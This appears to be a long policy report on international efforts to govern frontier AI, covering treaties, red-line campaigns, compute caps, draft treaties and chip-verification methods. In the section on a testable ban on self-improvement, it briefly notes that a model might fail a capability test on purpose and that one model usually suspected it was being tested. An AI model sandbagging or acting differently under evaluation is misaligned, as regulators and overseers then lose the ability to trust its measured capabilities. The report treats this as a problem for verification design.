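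These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch treaty register, Overheid.nl. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. A commentary published by CircleID (2024) criticised the leeway states have over private companies, the security exemption and the lack of red lines, but was "cautiously optimistic" overall.

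For frontier AI, the research exemption matters more than either of those. The convention does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house could rely on this exemption. A lawyer could argue that the exemption does not apply to a model capable of escaping its developer, because such a model threatens everyone's rights, but no court has decided the point. Each party must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but is free to decide that none do.

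The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. Far fewer had ratified it. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, but in June it still listed Canada, Japan, Israel, Georgia and Iceland, among others, as having only signed. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. EU countries have not signed separately, as the EU acts for them here, so those three will probably have to come from the 19 members outside the EU.

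Ratification would also change less than it appears to. According to ENSURED's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, the EU needed a text that would not conflict with its AI Act. The convention therefore probably adds little to what European developers already have to do. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, but signing alone does not bind it. China took no part in the negotiations.

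### The UN Global Dialogue

Most countries took part in none of these talks. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, alongside the scientific panel, partly to include these countries. The Dialogue is an annual meeting on non-military AI, open to every UN member.

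The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes it as one of several meetings at which the United States and China moved further apart. China has long favoured a UN-led process, which the United States has opposed. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. In January 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed giving it a roadmap towards a framework instrument with annexes, instead of another declaration. This would at least give the annual meetings something to work towards, as the Berlin deadline did for climate negotiations. But the General Assembly would have to agree, and it would be negotiating despite opposition from the United States, which hosts most frontier developers.

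Some governments want to go faster. In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched a call for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*.

### CIGI's proposed convention

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, is the most detailed plan for a worldwide convention. It describes the convention's components but does not draft numbered articles.

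The convention's objective would be "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI on behalf of all humanity. Under its principles, states would share benefits and risks fairly, prepare for the worst case, and limit each other's sovereignty only as far as the problem requires. The convention would create a Conference of the Parties and probably no other bodies, to speed up agreement. The remaining clauses would cover reviews, compliance and disputes.

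The specifics would go into protocols, and the paper suggests nine. Three concern benefits: access to safe AI, global public goods, and sharing the gains from higher productivity. Four concern risks: public safety, concentrated power, AI that is too persuasive, and military use. The last two concern how humanity should make decisions about future AI, including AI that might be sentient. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want governments to start with public safety, because the harm could be extreme, time may be short, and no country gains from a global catastrophe.

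A state that joined the safety protocol would accept three main duties. It would not allow anyone under its effective control to develop or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community authorised it. It would enforce common standards on developers and on companies that rent out computing power. It would also cooperate with verification, including monitoring of AI facilities on its territory. How strict the rules are would depend on the system's assessed risk.

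| Assessed risk to global public safety | What the protocol would allow |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Each government regulates the system as it likes |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until safeguards bring the risk down |

A council of governments would set the boundaries between these tiers and decide on penalties. A scientific commission would estimate the risk of each type of system, an agency would set licensing standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. If AI progress were slow and safety research went well, most systems would stay in the top two rows and the laboratory would have little to do. If capabilities grew faster than the ability to control them, the same institutions could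 move systems down the table without a new treaty. The main advantage of this design is that negotiators do not have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI will become.

They would still have to agree on how much danger is too much. As one possible reference point, the paper mentions nuclear power, where the chance of severe core damage must typically be below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Applied to AI, that figure would be far too lax. If 20 frontier systems each carried an independent risk of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 50 years would be

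1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(20 × 50) ≈ 9.5%

Damage to a reactor core is at worst a regional disaster, and often much less, whereas this protocol concerns harm to the whole world.

Measuring the risk is harder still. Reactor engineers can test components, but the commission would have to assess a model before anyone had trained it, presumably from its training compute and the behaviour of earlier models. Where scientists disagree, the paper recommends using the most conservative of the reasonable estimates. If these ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred, the council would act on one in a hundred. The burden of producing better evidence would then fall on developers, which seems right for irreversible harm, but deciding whose estimates count as reasonable would become intensely political. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the science of risk assessment is immature, that much of the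 technology for monitoring computing power is not ready, and that nobody has worked out how to persuade states to join institutions that would restrain them.

Because each protocol is optional, a government could join the protocols on benefits, take its share of the gains, and refuse the one on safety. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest a core group could adopt the safety protocol first, but say it must eventually apply everywhere.

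### The Manchester Compact

Britain's plan is more modest and has a date. Andy Burnham told reporters in September 2026 that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November, as the AI Security Institute's warning about recursive self-improvement became public, Burnham called for urgent agreement on four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office has published them only as broad aims, so their effect depends largely on the details negotiators add.

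*Human control.* AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The institute says developers cannot yet guarantee this. Governments that made this guardrail a condition for training would therefore have to halt frontier development, while treating it as an aspiration would not stop any development.

Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about AI's risks and report incidents quickly. These rules are probably the easiest to agree on, because California and the EU already impose versions of them on the largest developers.

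Outside experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. Britain has offered the institute's help to other countries and to companies. The compact would need to specify whether the checks happen before training, before internal use or only before release, and what happens if a model fails.

*Beneficial use.* The public should be able to trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Nobody can guarantee this for an open-weight model, so a strict version of the principle would conflict with the business of Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which release open-weight models.

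The timetable is tight. The institute is due to publish proposals for new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency from America and wants an agreement at the Manchester summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has acknowledged governments may need to introduce safeguards sooner. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) judges from Burnham's first four months in office that the timetable could shift dramatically.

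According to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Burnham hopes to follow Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who brought governments together in 2009 to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis. The precedent is useful because it offers a way to make promises firmer without a protocol. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board, which has no treaty behind it, and backed new capital standards for banks. Central bankers and regulators agreed on those standards, known as Basel III, in 2010, and countries began writing them into national law from 2013. That was far quicker than Kyoto. But Brown had advantages that Burnham lacks, because in 2009 the disaster had already happened, the American government wanted action, and bank regulators had worked together for decades.

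The largest obstacle is the United States. President Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings of existential risk a "HOAX". According to Stan (2026) in *'Rise to this moment'*, he also rejects the kind of global AI rules that Burnham wants, although the two governments are building an AI defence partnership. Because the G20 works by consensus, an American refusal could reduce the compact to a few harmless sentences. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it may accept general language on human control, but it has less reason to welcome outside experts into its laboratories.

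Burnham could go ahead with a coalition of willing countries, perhaps starting with those that backed Norway and Finland. This group would include many of the customers for frontier AI but few of its developers. It could agree on common tests and refuse to buy models that fail them, but it could not stop a training run in the United States or China.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the British government was still struggling to agree on how far domestic rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, for which there is no timetable. This spares British companies from rules that might later change, but it also means Britain will be asking other countries to accept guardrails it has not imposed on Google DeepMind in London.

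### Breadth against speed

Supporters of the gradual approach argue that a reluctant state will join a process that requires little of it, and that membership then draws it further in. Its officials attend the meetings, its scientists help write the reports, and refusing the next step becomes embarrassing. The climate convention supports the claim that reluctant states will join, since it took only 15 months to negotiate and almost every state joined. The claim that membership draws states further in is weaker. The United States joined the convention but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, and in January 2026 Trump ordered its withdrawal from the convention itself.

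Critics reply that talks on principles use up time and let governments appear to act. A late climate protocol still helps, because every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided reduces the damage, but an AI protocol that arrives after a permanent loss of control is useless. Four years will separate Bletchley from Manchester, and AI has already gone from writing short programs to doing part of the research on its own successors.

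Which side is right depends on how soon the danger comes. Suppose that a framework convention has a 60% chance of leading to binding limits, after five years, and that a direct attempt at a strict treaty has only a 30% chance but takes three. Let h be the chance each year that a catastrophe occurs if there are no limits. The chance of getting limits in time is then

framework first: 0.6 × (1 − h)⁵

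strict treaty first: 0.3 × (1 − h)³

If h is 10%, the framework has a 35% chance of succeeding in time and the strict treaty has a 22% chance. If h is 40%, the chances fall to 5% and 6%. They are equal when h is about 29%. The inputs are guesses, but the comparison shows that the case for starting with a framework depends on having several years to spare. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 should be much less patient with frameworks than someone who expects progress to slow down. At high values of h, neither route is likely to succeed in time, which is an argument for measures that don't need a treaty.

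Governments can pursue a framework convention and specific obligations together. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the convention and its first protocol as soon as possible. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a hybrid that combines a framework's broad scope with specific obligations from the start. The hybrid looks like the best version of the idea. A short text could require governments to report large training runs from the day it takes effect and leave limits on those runs to a protocol. However, each specific duty gives reluctant states another reason not to join.

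### Whether any text would forbid a dangerous training run

As of December 2026, no international text clearly prohibited a company from training a model that the company's own scientists thought it might be unable to control.

| Text | Binding? | Would it forbid the training run? |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit declarations | No | No |
| G20 ministers' statement, September 2026 | No | No, it leaves AI rules to each country |
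| UN Global Dialogue | No | No, it is a forum for discussion |
| Council of Europe convention | On parties, once in force | Probably not, because it largely exempts research before release |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Undecided | Only if human control became a condition for training |
| CIGI safety protocol (proposed) | On states that joined | Yes, if the council judged the risk unacceptable |

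The EU's AI Act, a regional law, is the closest thing in force to international regulation of advanced AI. A developer that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market must assess and reduce that risk, and the European Commission can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Such an order would not cover a model that a company trained elsewhere and never offered in the EU.

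## Bans and limits on AI training

To ban dangerous training runs, governments need a way to identify them before they cause harm. They could ban certain capabilities and uses outright, which campaigners call drawing red lines. They could also cap training compute, which developers can calculate in advance but which is only a rough measure of danger. By December 2026, neither approach had become international law, though there were well-developed proposals for both.

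### The campaign for red lines

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a think tank, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories want governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

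The call doesn't specify any red lines, because the organisers want scientists and diplomats to define them, but the organisers do give examples. Uses that might be banned include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, mass surveillance, and killing people with weapons that no human meaningfully controls. The examples also cover behaviours of an AI system, such as helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, or copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation. Banning a use leaves the model legal and punishes whoever misuses it, so it cannot stop a company from building a model that nobody can control. Banning a behaviour might stop this, if inspectors can detect the behaviour early enough.

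In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. This shows that rivals can agree to limits on AI, but this limit was easy to accept because neither government wanted software to make launch decisions. Both would sacrifice far more by giving up self-improving AI.

The organisers hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines in New Delhi in February 2026, define them at the UN Global Dialogue in July, and take the first step towards treaty negotiations by December. A few weeks before the December deadline, governments had not agreed on any red lines. They came closest in September, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed a call led by Norway and Finland for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The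 same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if they meet that deadline, the framework could come almost a year after the campaign's.

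### A testable ban on self-improvement

The organisers have since prioritised the danger of recursive self-improvement. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) urges governments to limit it until developers can do it safely. Companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. The organisers want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify.

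The example on the campaign's website would not work as a legal rule. It would ban systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company could therefore comply by having its managers approve a fully automated research programme, even if they understood little of what the programme did. The rule would also need a numerical threshold for "significantly".

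A legal limit could apply to the share of a company's research that AI leads. Anthropic put its own share at 26% in September 2026. But the company decides what counts as leading, and could lower the figure by having an engineer click "approve" at each step. A limit could instead apply to how much AI speeds up research, which is closer to the actual danger but very hard to measure. METR estimated Anthropic's overall pace at 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so a limit of twice the historical rate would fall well within the margin of error.

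A standard test would be harder to dispute. For example, inspectors could give a model a fixed budget of chips and one week to work without human help. Its task would be to find a way to train a small model to a set standard with 20% less compute than the best published method. If it succeeded in more than 10% of attempts, the developer would need a licence to use it for AI research. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time, so 30 straight failures would be fairly good evidence that a model is below the limit.

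But 10% is probably too lenient. A company can run thousands of attempts at once, and even a 1% success rate would yield about ten discoveries per thousand attempts. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 straight failures and cost ten times as much. The model might also fail on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra usually suspected it was being tested, and a developer that wanted to avoid the licence could train its model to do badly. The test would have to come before the company used the model for its own research.

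Some scientists would combine tests with a simpler trigger. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a group that includes leading Chinese and Western researchers, asked governments to register all models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Registration would help governments know where to look, but they would need a further measure, such as a compute cap, to stop a training run.

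### The arithmetic of compute caps

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would rather limit what models can do. They settled for compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Compute is easy to work out:

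training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

If 1,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, together they reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in two of the draft treaties below, in about 29 days. A company with 100,000 such chips would reach it in about seven hours.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the frontier. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times higher, and by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models above that level, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal. Scholefield and colleagues found that other proposals set their main threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and they wanted to leave room for better methods.

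That room would not last long. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. After t years, a fixed cap permits what first needed

cap × 3ᵗ

Two years after governments set a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could legally train a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the cap was set. To keep that model banned, governments would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If they left the cap unchanged, then after a little over four years developers could legally train a model that originally needed 10²⁶ FLOP.

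The threefold rate is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is almost two years of progress at the average rate. A yearly review of the cap could come too late to account for another such jump.

### Three draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), the earliest of the three, contains a full treaty text. Scholefield and colleagues (2025) recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty and list its provisions. MIRI's agreement, from November 2025, has fifteen articles and is by far the most detailed.

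| Clause | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | None in advance; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Oversight below the ban | Regulation above 10²¹ FLOP | Audits above a threshold that AI safety institutes choose | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP |
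| Chips | States report large concentrations | Cloud companies report customers' use | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must be in monitored facilities |
| Research on AI methods | No separate limit | No separate limit | Banned or monitored if it leads towards superintelligence or undermines checks |
| Exemptions | None for military use | None for military use or an international laboratory | Possible for safety tests, medicine, self-driving cars and similar uses |
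| Changing the limits | Review at least once a year | AI safety institutes decide | Technical body decides, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Not drafted | Twelve months' notice, and loss of large chip clusters |

Miotti's treaty is the bluntest of these proposals. It would require states to prohibit developing, possessing or using any system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and to ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute. Because the ban covers possession and use, it would outlaw GPT-4 and dozens of later models that people already rely on. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after only two states had ratified it, so two countries with no frontier developers could bring it into force without restricting any frontier developer.

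The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would allow training above the threshold but subject it to audits at intervals that the institutes approve. The institutes could examine a model's inner workings and ask for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are below a set level. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would interfere much less with ordinary development than a fixed cap, and it would not require advance agreement about which models are dangerous.

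The proposal depends on reliable tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report disagreement about how to interpret the results. Luca Righetti, a researcher, argues that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous skills is probably safe, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from making a weapon. If the institutes had to prove that a model was dangerous, they might rarely be able to order a pause. The recommended wording is stricter, since it says the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that could have halted nearly all frontier training in 2026, when developers had no reliable way to show that their models would do what they intended.

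Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a developer that wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and an international technical body could pause the run if the model behaved worryingly. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission.

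The chip rule supports the training rule by requiring states to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days, where inspectors could check its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume a lower-precision number format than the figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ above does, which makes each chip more than twice as fast.

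The research rule covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered computers, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. The technical body would ban or monitor such work, and states could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on a specific application, such as diagnosing disease or designing materials, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. People could keep using existing models, and the body could authorise specialised training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

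An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could amend the agreement by consensus. Other members could suggest amendments but would not vote on them. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it makes the limits hard to weaken, but the rule also makes them equally hard to strengthen. The cap would need regular strengthening because efficiency gains keep eroding it.

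A state could leave the agreement with a year's notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a formula taken from arms control treaties. During that year it would have to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. For the United States or China, this would mean dismantling one of its most valuable industries to regain the freedom to use it. This requirement makes sense as a way to stop a state from joining, building up its chip industry and then leaving, but it would probably also deter governments from joining.

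MIRI does not expect governments to sign all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, and finally negotiate limits.

### Better methods and more thinking time

Miotti proposes to keep lowering the cap to offset efficiency gains. Scher and colleagues point out that this cannot go on for long, because the size of the clusters that inspectors must watch would have to fall at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would drop to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

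That is their main reason for restricting research. Suppose the restrictions slowed efficiency gains from 200% a year to 30%. Developers under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then need between 17 and 18 years, instead of four, to train a model as capable as one that once took 10²⁶. The 30% is a guess, and nobody has tried to suppress a field this large and commercially valuable. A cap alone might also slow efficiency gains, because researchers often need large experiments to test whether a new method works at scale.

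A training cap does not limit computation at the time of use, when a model can give better answers by reasoning for longer or by having many copies work on the same task. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The 1,000 chips from the earlier example could in theory generate 2 million tokens per second, enough for 100,000 copies each writing 20 tokens per second. Real systems are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even 10,000 copies would be a large workforce.

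Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. But they warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, with far more intrusive checks. By December 2026 that warning applied to models already in use. A cap on training alone would not stop these models from doing AI research, which was one of the main ways AI was advancing. The research ban would still make such work illegal, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to distinguish a model that is improving training methods from one that is writing ordinary software.

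### Distillation and open-weight models

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model is usually somewhat less capable but takes far less compute to train. A cap on training compute counts only what is used to train the new model. A company could therefore distil a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP before the treaty into a new one, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and stay under the cap.

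Inspectors under MIRI's agreement could prevent distillation in larger training runs by leaving it off the list of approved methods, because the agreement's definition of methods includes generating data. This would not work for runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, so it undermines limits on misuse more than limits on superintelligence.

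Open-weight models raise the same problem in a simpler form. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were free to download. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using these models. They try to stop anyone from improving them much by setting a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training. By their own figures, 16 H100s would reach that cap in about 73 days. Someone with $500,000 and no permit could therefore break this rule in under three months, but would need two years to break the main cap. Lowering the chip limit to eight, which they mention as an option, would only double these times.

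A cap also cannot undo earlier releases, such as that of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each release of a strong model raises the level of ability that would remain available under a later agreement. This is a good reason to act early, or to agree on rules for releases before agreeing on a cap.

### Science and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, and estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers between them. But a ban on publishing or teaching certain methods would also affect the roughly 70,000 people who attend the major AI conferences and the many millions who know the basics.

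The boundary between permitted and forbidden research would also be hard to draw. Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a way to train its cancer-detection model with a third of the usual compute. MIRI's agreement encourages medical research, but if the method works equally well for language models, it is also the kind of research the agreement forbids. Officials would have to decide whether to allow it, probably before the laboratory could publish.

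American law offers some precedent. Since 1946 the government has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent for MIRI. The United States classed it as a munition until 1996, but strong encryption spread anyway. AI methods resemble cryptography more than nuclear weapons, because anyone can try them without rare materials. Frontier training, however, requires large numbers of chips.

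A halt would also delay useful technology. MIRI's researchers acknowledge this, along with the costs to industry and the loss of America's lead, but say that existing models would stay available and that the exemptions would protect much of medicine. How much delay is worth accepting depends almost entirely on how large the danger is. If more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million deaths each year, every year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. A halt that lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today, and would justify about 13 years of delay. A reduction of a hundredth of a point would justify about seven weeks.

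The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would favour a longer halt. It also assumes that a halt makes people safer. If a halt mainly drove development into secret military projects, it could raise the risk, and then even seven weeks would be too long.

### How a halt would end

Miotti would let an international agency lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that researchers would first need a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreement that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build it. World leaders might want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold or a deadline.

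Requiring proof that a method works on systems that nobody is allowed to build is somewhat circular. The exemption for safety tests could help a little, since it allows some larger training runs under supervision. Researchers can also learn a lot from existing models, but success with those would be only partial evidence about far more capable ones.

Raising the cap in steps would be more practical than lifting it at once. Regulators could triple it, study the resulting models for six months, and triple it again only if the safety methods still worked. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP would take seven steps and three and a half years. Steps would also prevent companies that had accumulated chips during the halt from suddenly training much larger models. MIRI's agreement addresses this danger by letting the council limit chip production.

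Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, because AI could soon do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be good enough to solve alignment and more capable ones may not be trustworthy enough to help. They think even a five-year pause might be too short, so they would prepare for a long pause that leaders could end early.

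A halt to AI training might be difficult to cut short. MIRI's agreement has no end date, so as long as the United States and China run the council, both would have to agree to end the halt. Either government could block this indefinitely if it feared falling behind afterwards. If the agreement instead expired after five years unless both renewed it, either could end the halt by refusing to renew. Governments that worry most about superintelligence should prefer the agreement with no end date, and those that worry most about a permanent US–Chinese veto over technology should prefer the one that expires.

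The conditional treaty needs no general rule for ending pauses, because each pause applies to one model and ends when the institutes clear it. But a developer could change its model slightly and apply again. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong clearance in ten reviews would be about 40%.

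## Verification: checking that others comply

A government that accepts a compute cap needs to know whether its rivals are keeping to it. If it stopped large training runs while a rival secretly continued, it would fall behind and still face the danger. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Here, one government has to become confident that a rival is not training a forbidden model, without learning the rival's secrets.

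Those two aims conflict. An inspector who could read everything on a company's chips would soon know whether it was training such a model, but could also copy the model. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led that work, notes that a scheme suitable for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets. Compliance is also harder to prove than a breach, because one illegal training run is enough to prove a breach but no single observation can rule out all such runs.

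Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking declared uses of chips and looking for undeclared ones. Undeclared uses could take place in data centres that inspectors know about or in hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

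The checks follow a chip from the factory to the work it does.

| Check | What inspectors observe | What it can prove | What it reveals | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory count | Chips and parts leaving the few plants that make them | How many new chips exist | Output and customers | Feasible, but no international system |
| Location check | How fast a chip answers a signal | That the chip is within a certain distance | Rough location | Demonstrated, but not yet required |
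| Site inspection | Serial numbers, cabling, camera footage | That declared chips are present, or switched off | Size and layout of the site | Usable |
| Network recording | Fingerprints of data entering and leaving | That the operator has not altered its records | Timing and volume of traffic | Designed |
| Power measurement | Electric current or power | Whether activity looks like training | Rough pattern of activity | Tested on one chip and in simulation |
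| Re-running work | Samples of declared work, repeated elsewhere | That the declared work was real | Models and data, but only to a secure facility | Needed a facility that both sides trust |
| Search for hidden sites | Satellite images, electricity use, intelligence, tips | That a site needs explaining | Intelligence sources, perhaps military sites | Worked for large sites |

### Counting chips at the factory

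*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Several small sites may be able to share a training run, but they all need chips, which few factories can make. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories make the main component of nearly all AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip there and follow it through testing, packaging and installation.

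Inspectors could check the chip count against deliveries from suppliers of other parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that frontier chips need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Each Nvidia H200 chip contains six stacks of this memory. If the memory makers delivered 600,000 stacks for H200s and the register showed only 80,000 chips, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 120,000 stacks. Some would be spares or scrap, so this comparison is better at finding large discrepancies than small ones.

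Small discrepancies in the chip count matter. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If 0.1% of them went missing and performed like H100s, they could reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half. The count would also have to cover the Chinese factories that make Huawei's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

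### Registering chips and checking where they are

Companies had already bought millions of chips before any agreement existed, so a register would have to start with declarations. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Public information gives them a fair starting point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, though inspectors can't determine a chip's location from its ownership alone. They think investigators could trace the owners of many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

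Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a chip could help to show where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. That rules out mainland China, which is about 2,000 km from the city. A slow answer does not prove that the chip is farther away, because a busy network can delay the signal. The method does not show inspectors the chip's exact position or the data it is processing.

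Someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the secret key that identifies it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) instead identified chips by features of their hardware, and correctly recognised up to 100% of them. The tests covered only a small number of chips, so it is unclear whether the method would work on millions.

Location checks are closer to routine use than most other new methods because the United States wants them for its export controls. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations on H100 chips. The checks are clearly needed, since C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and via Southeast Asia.

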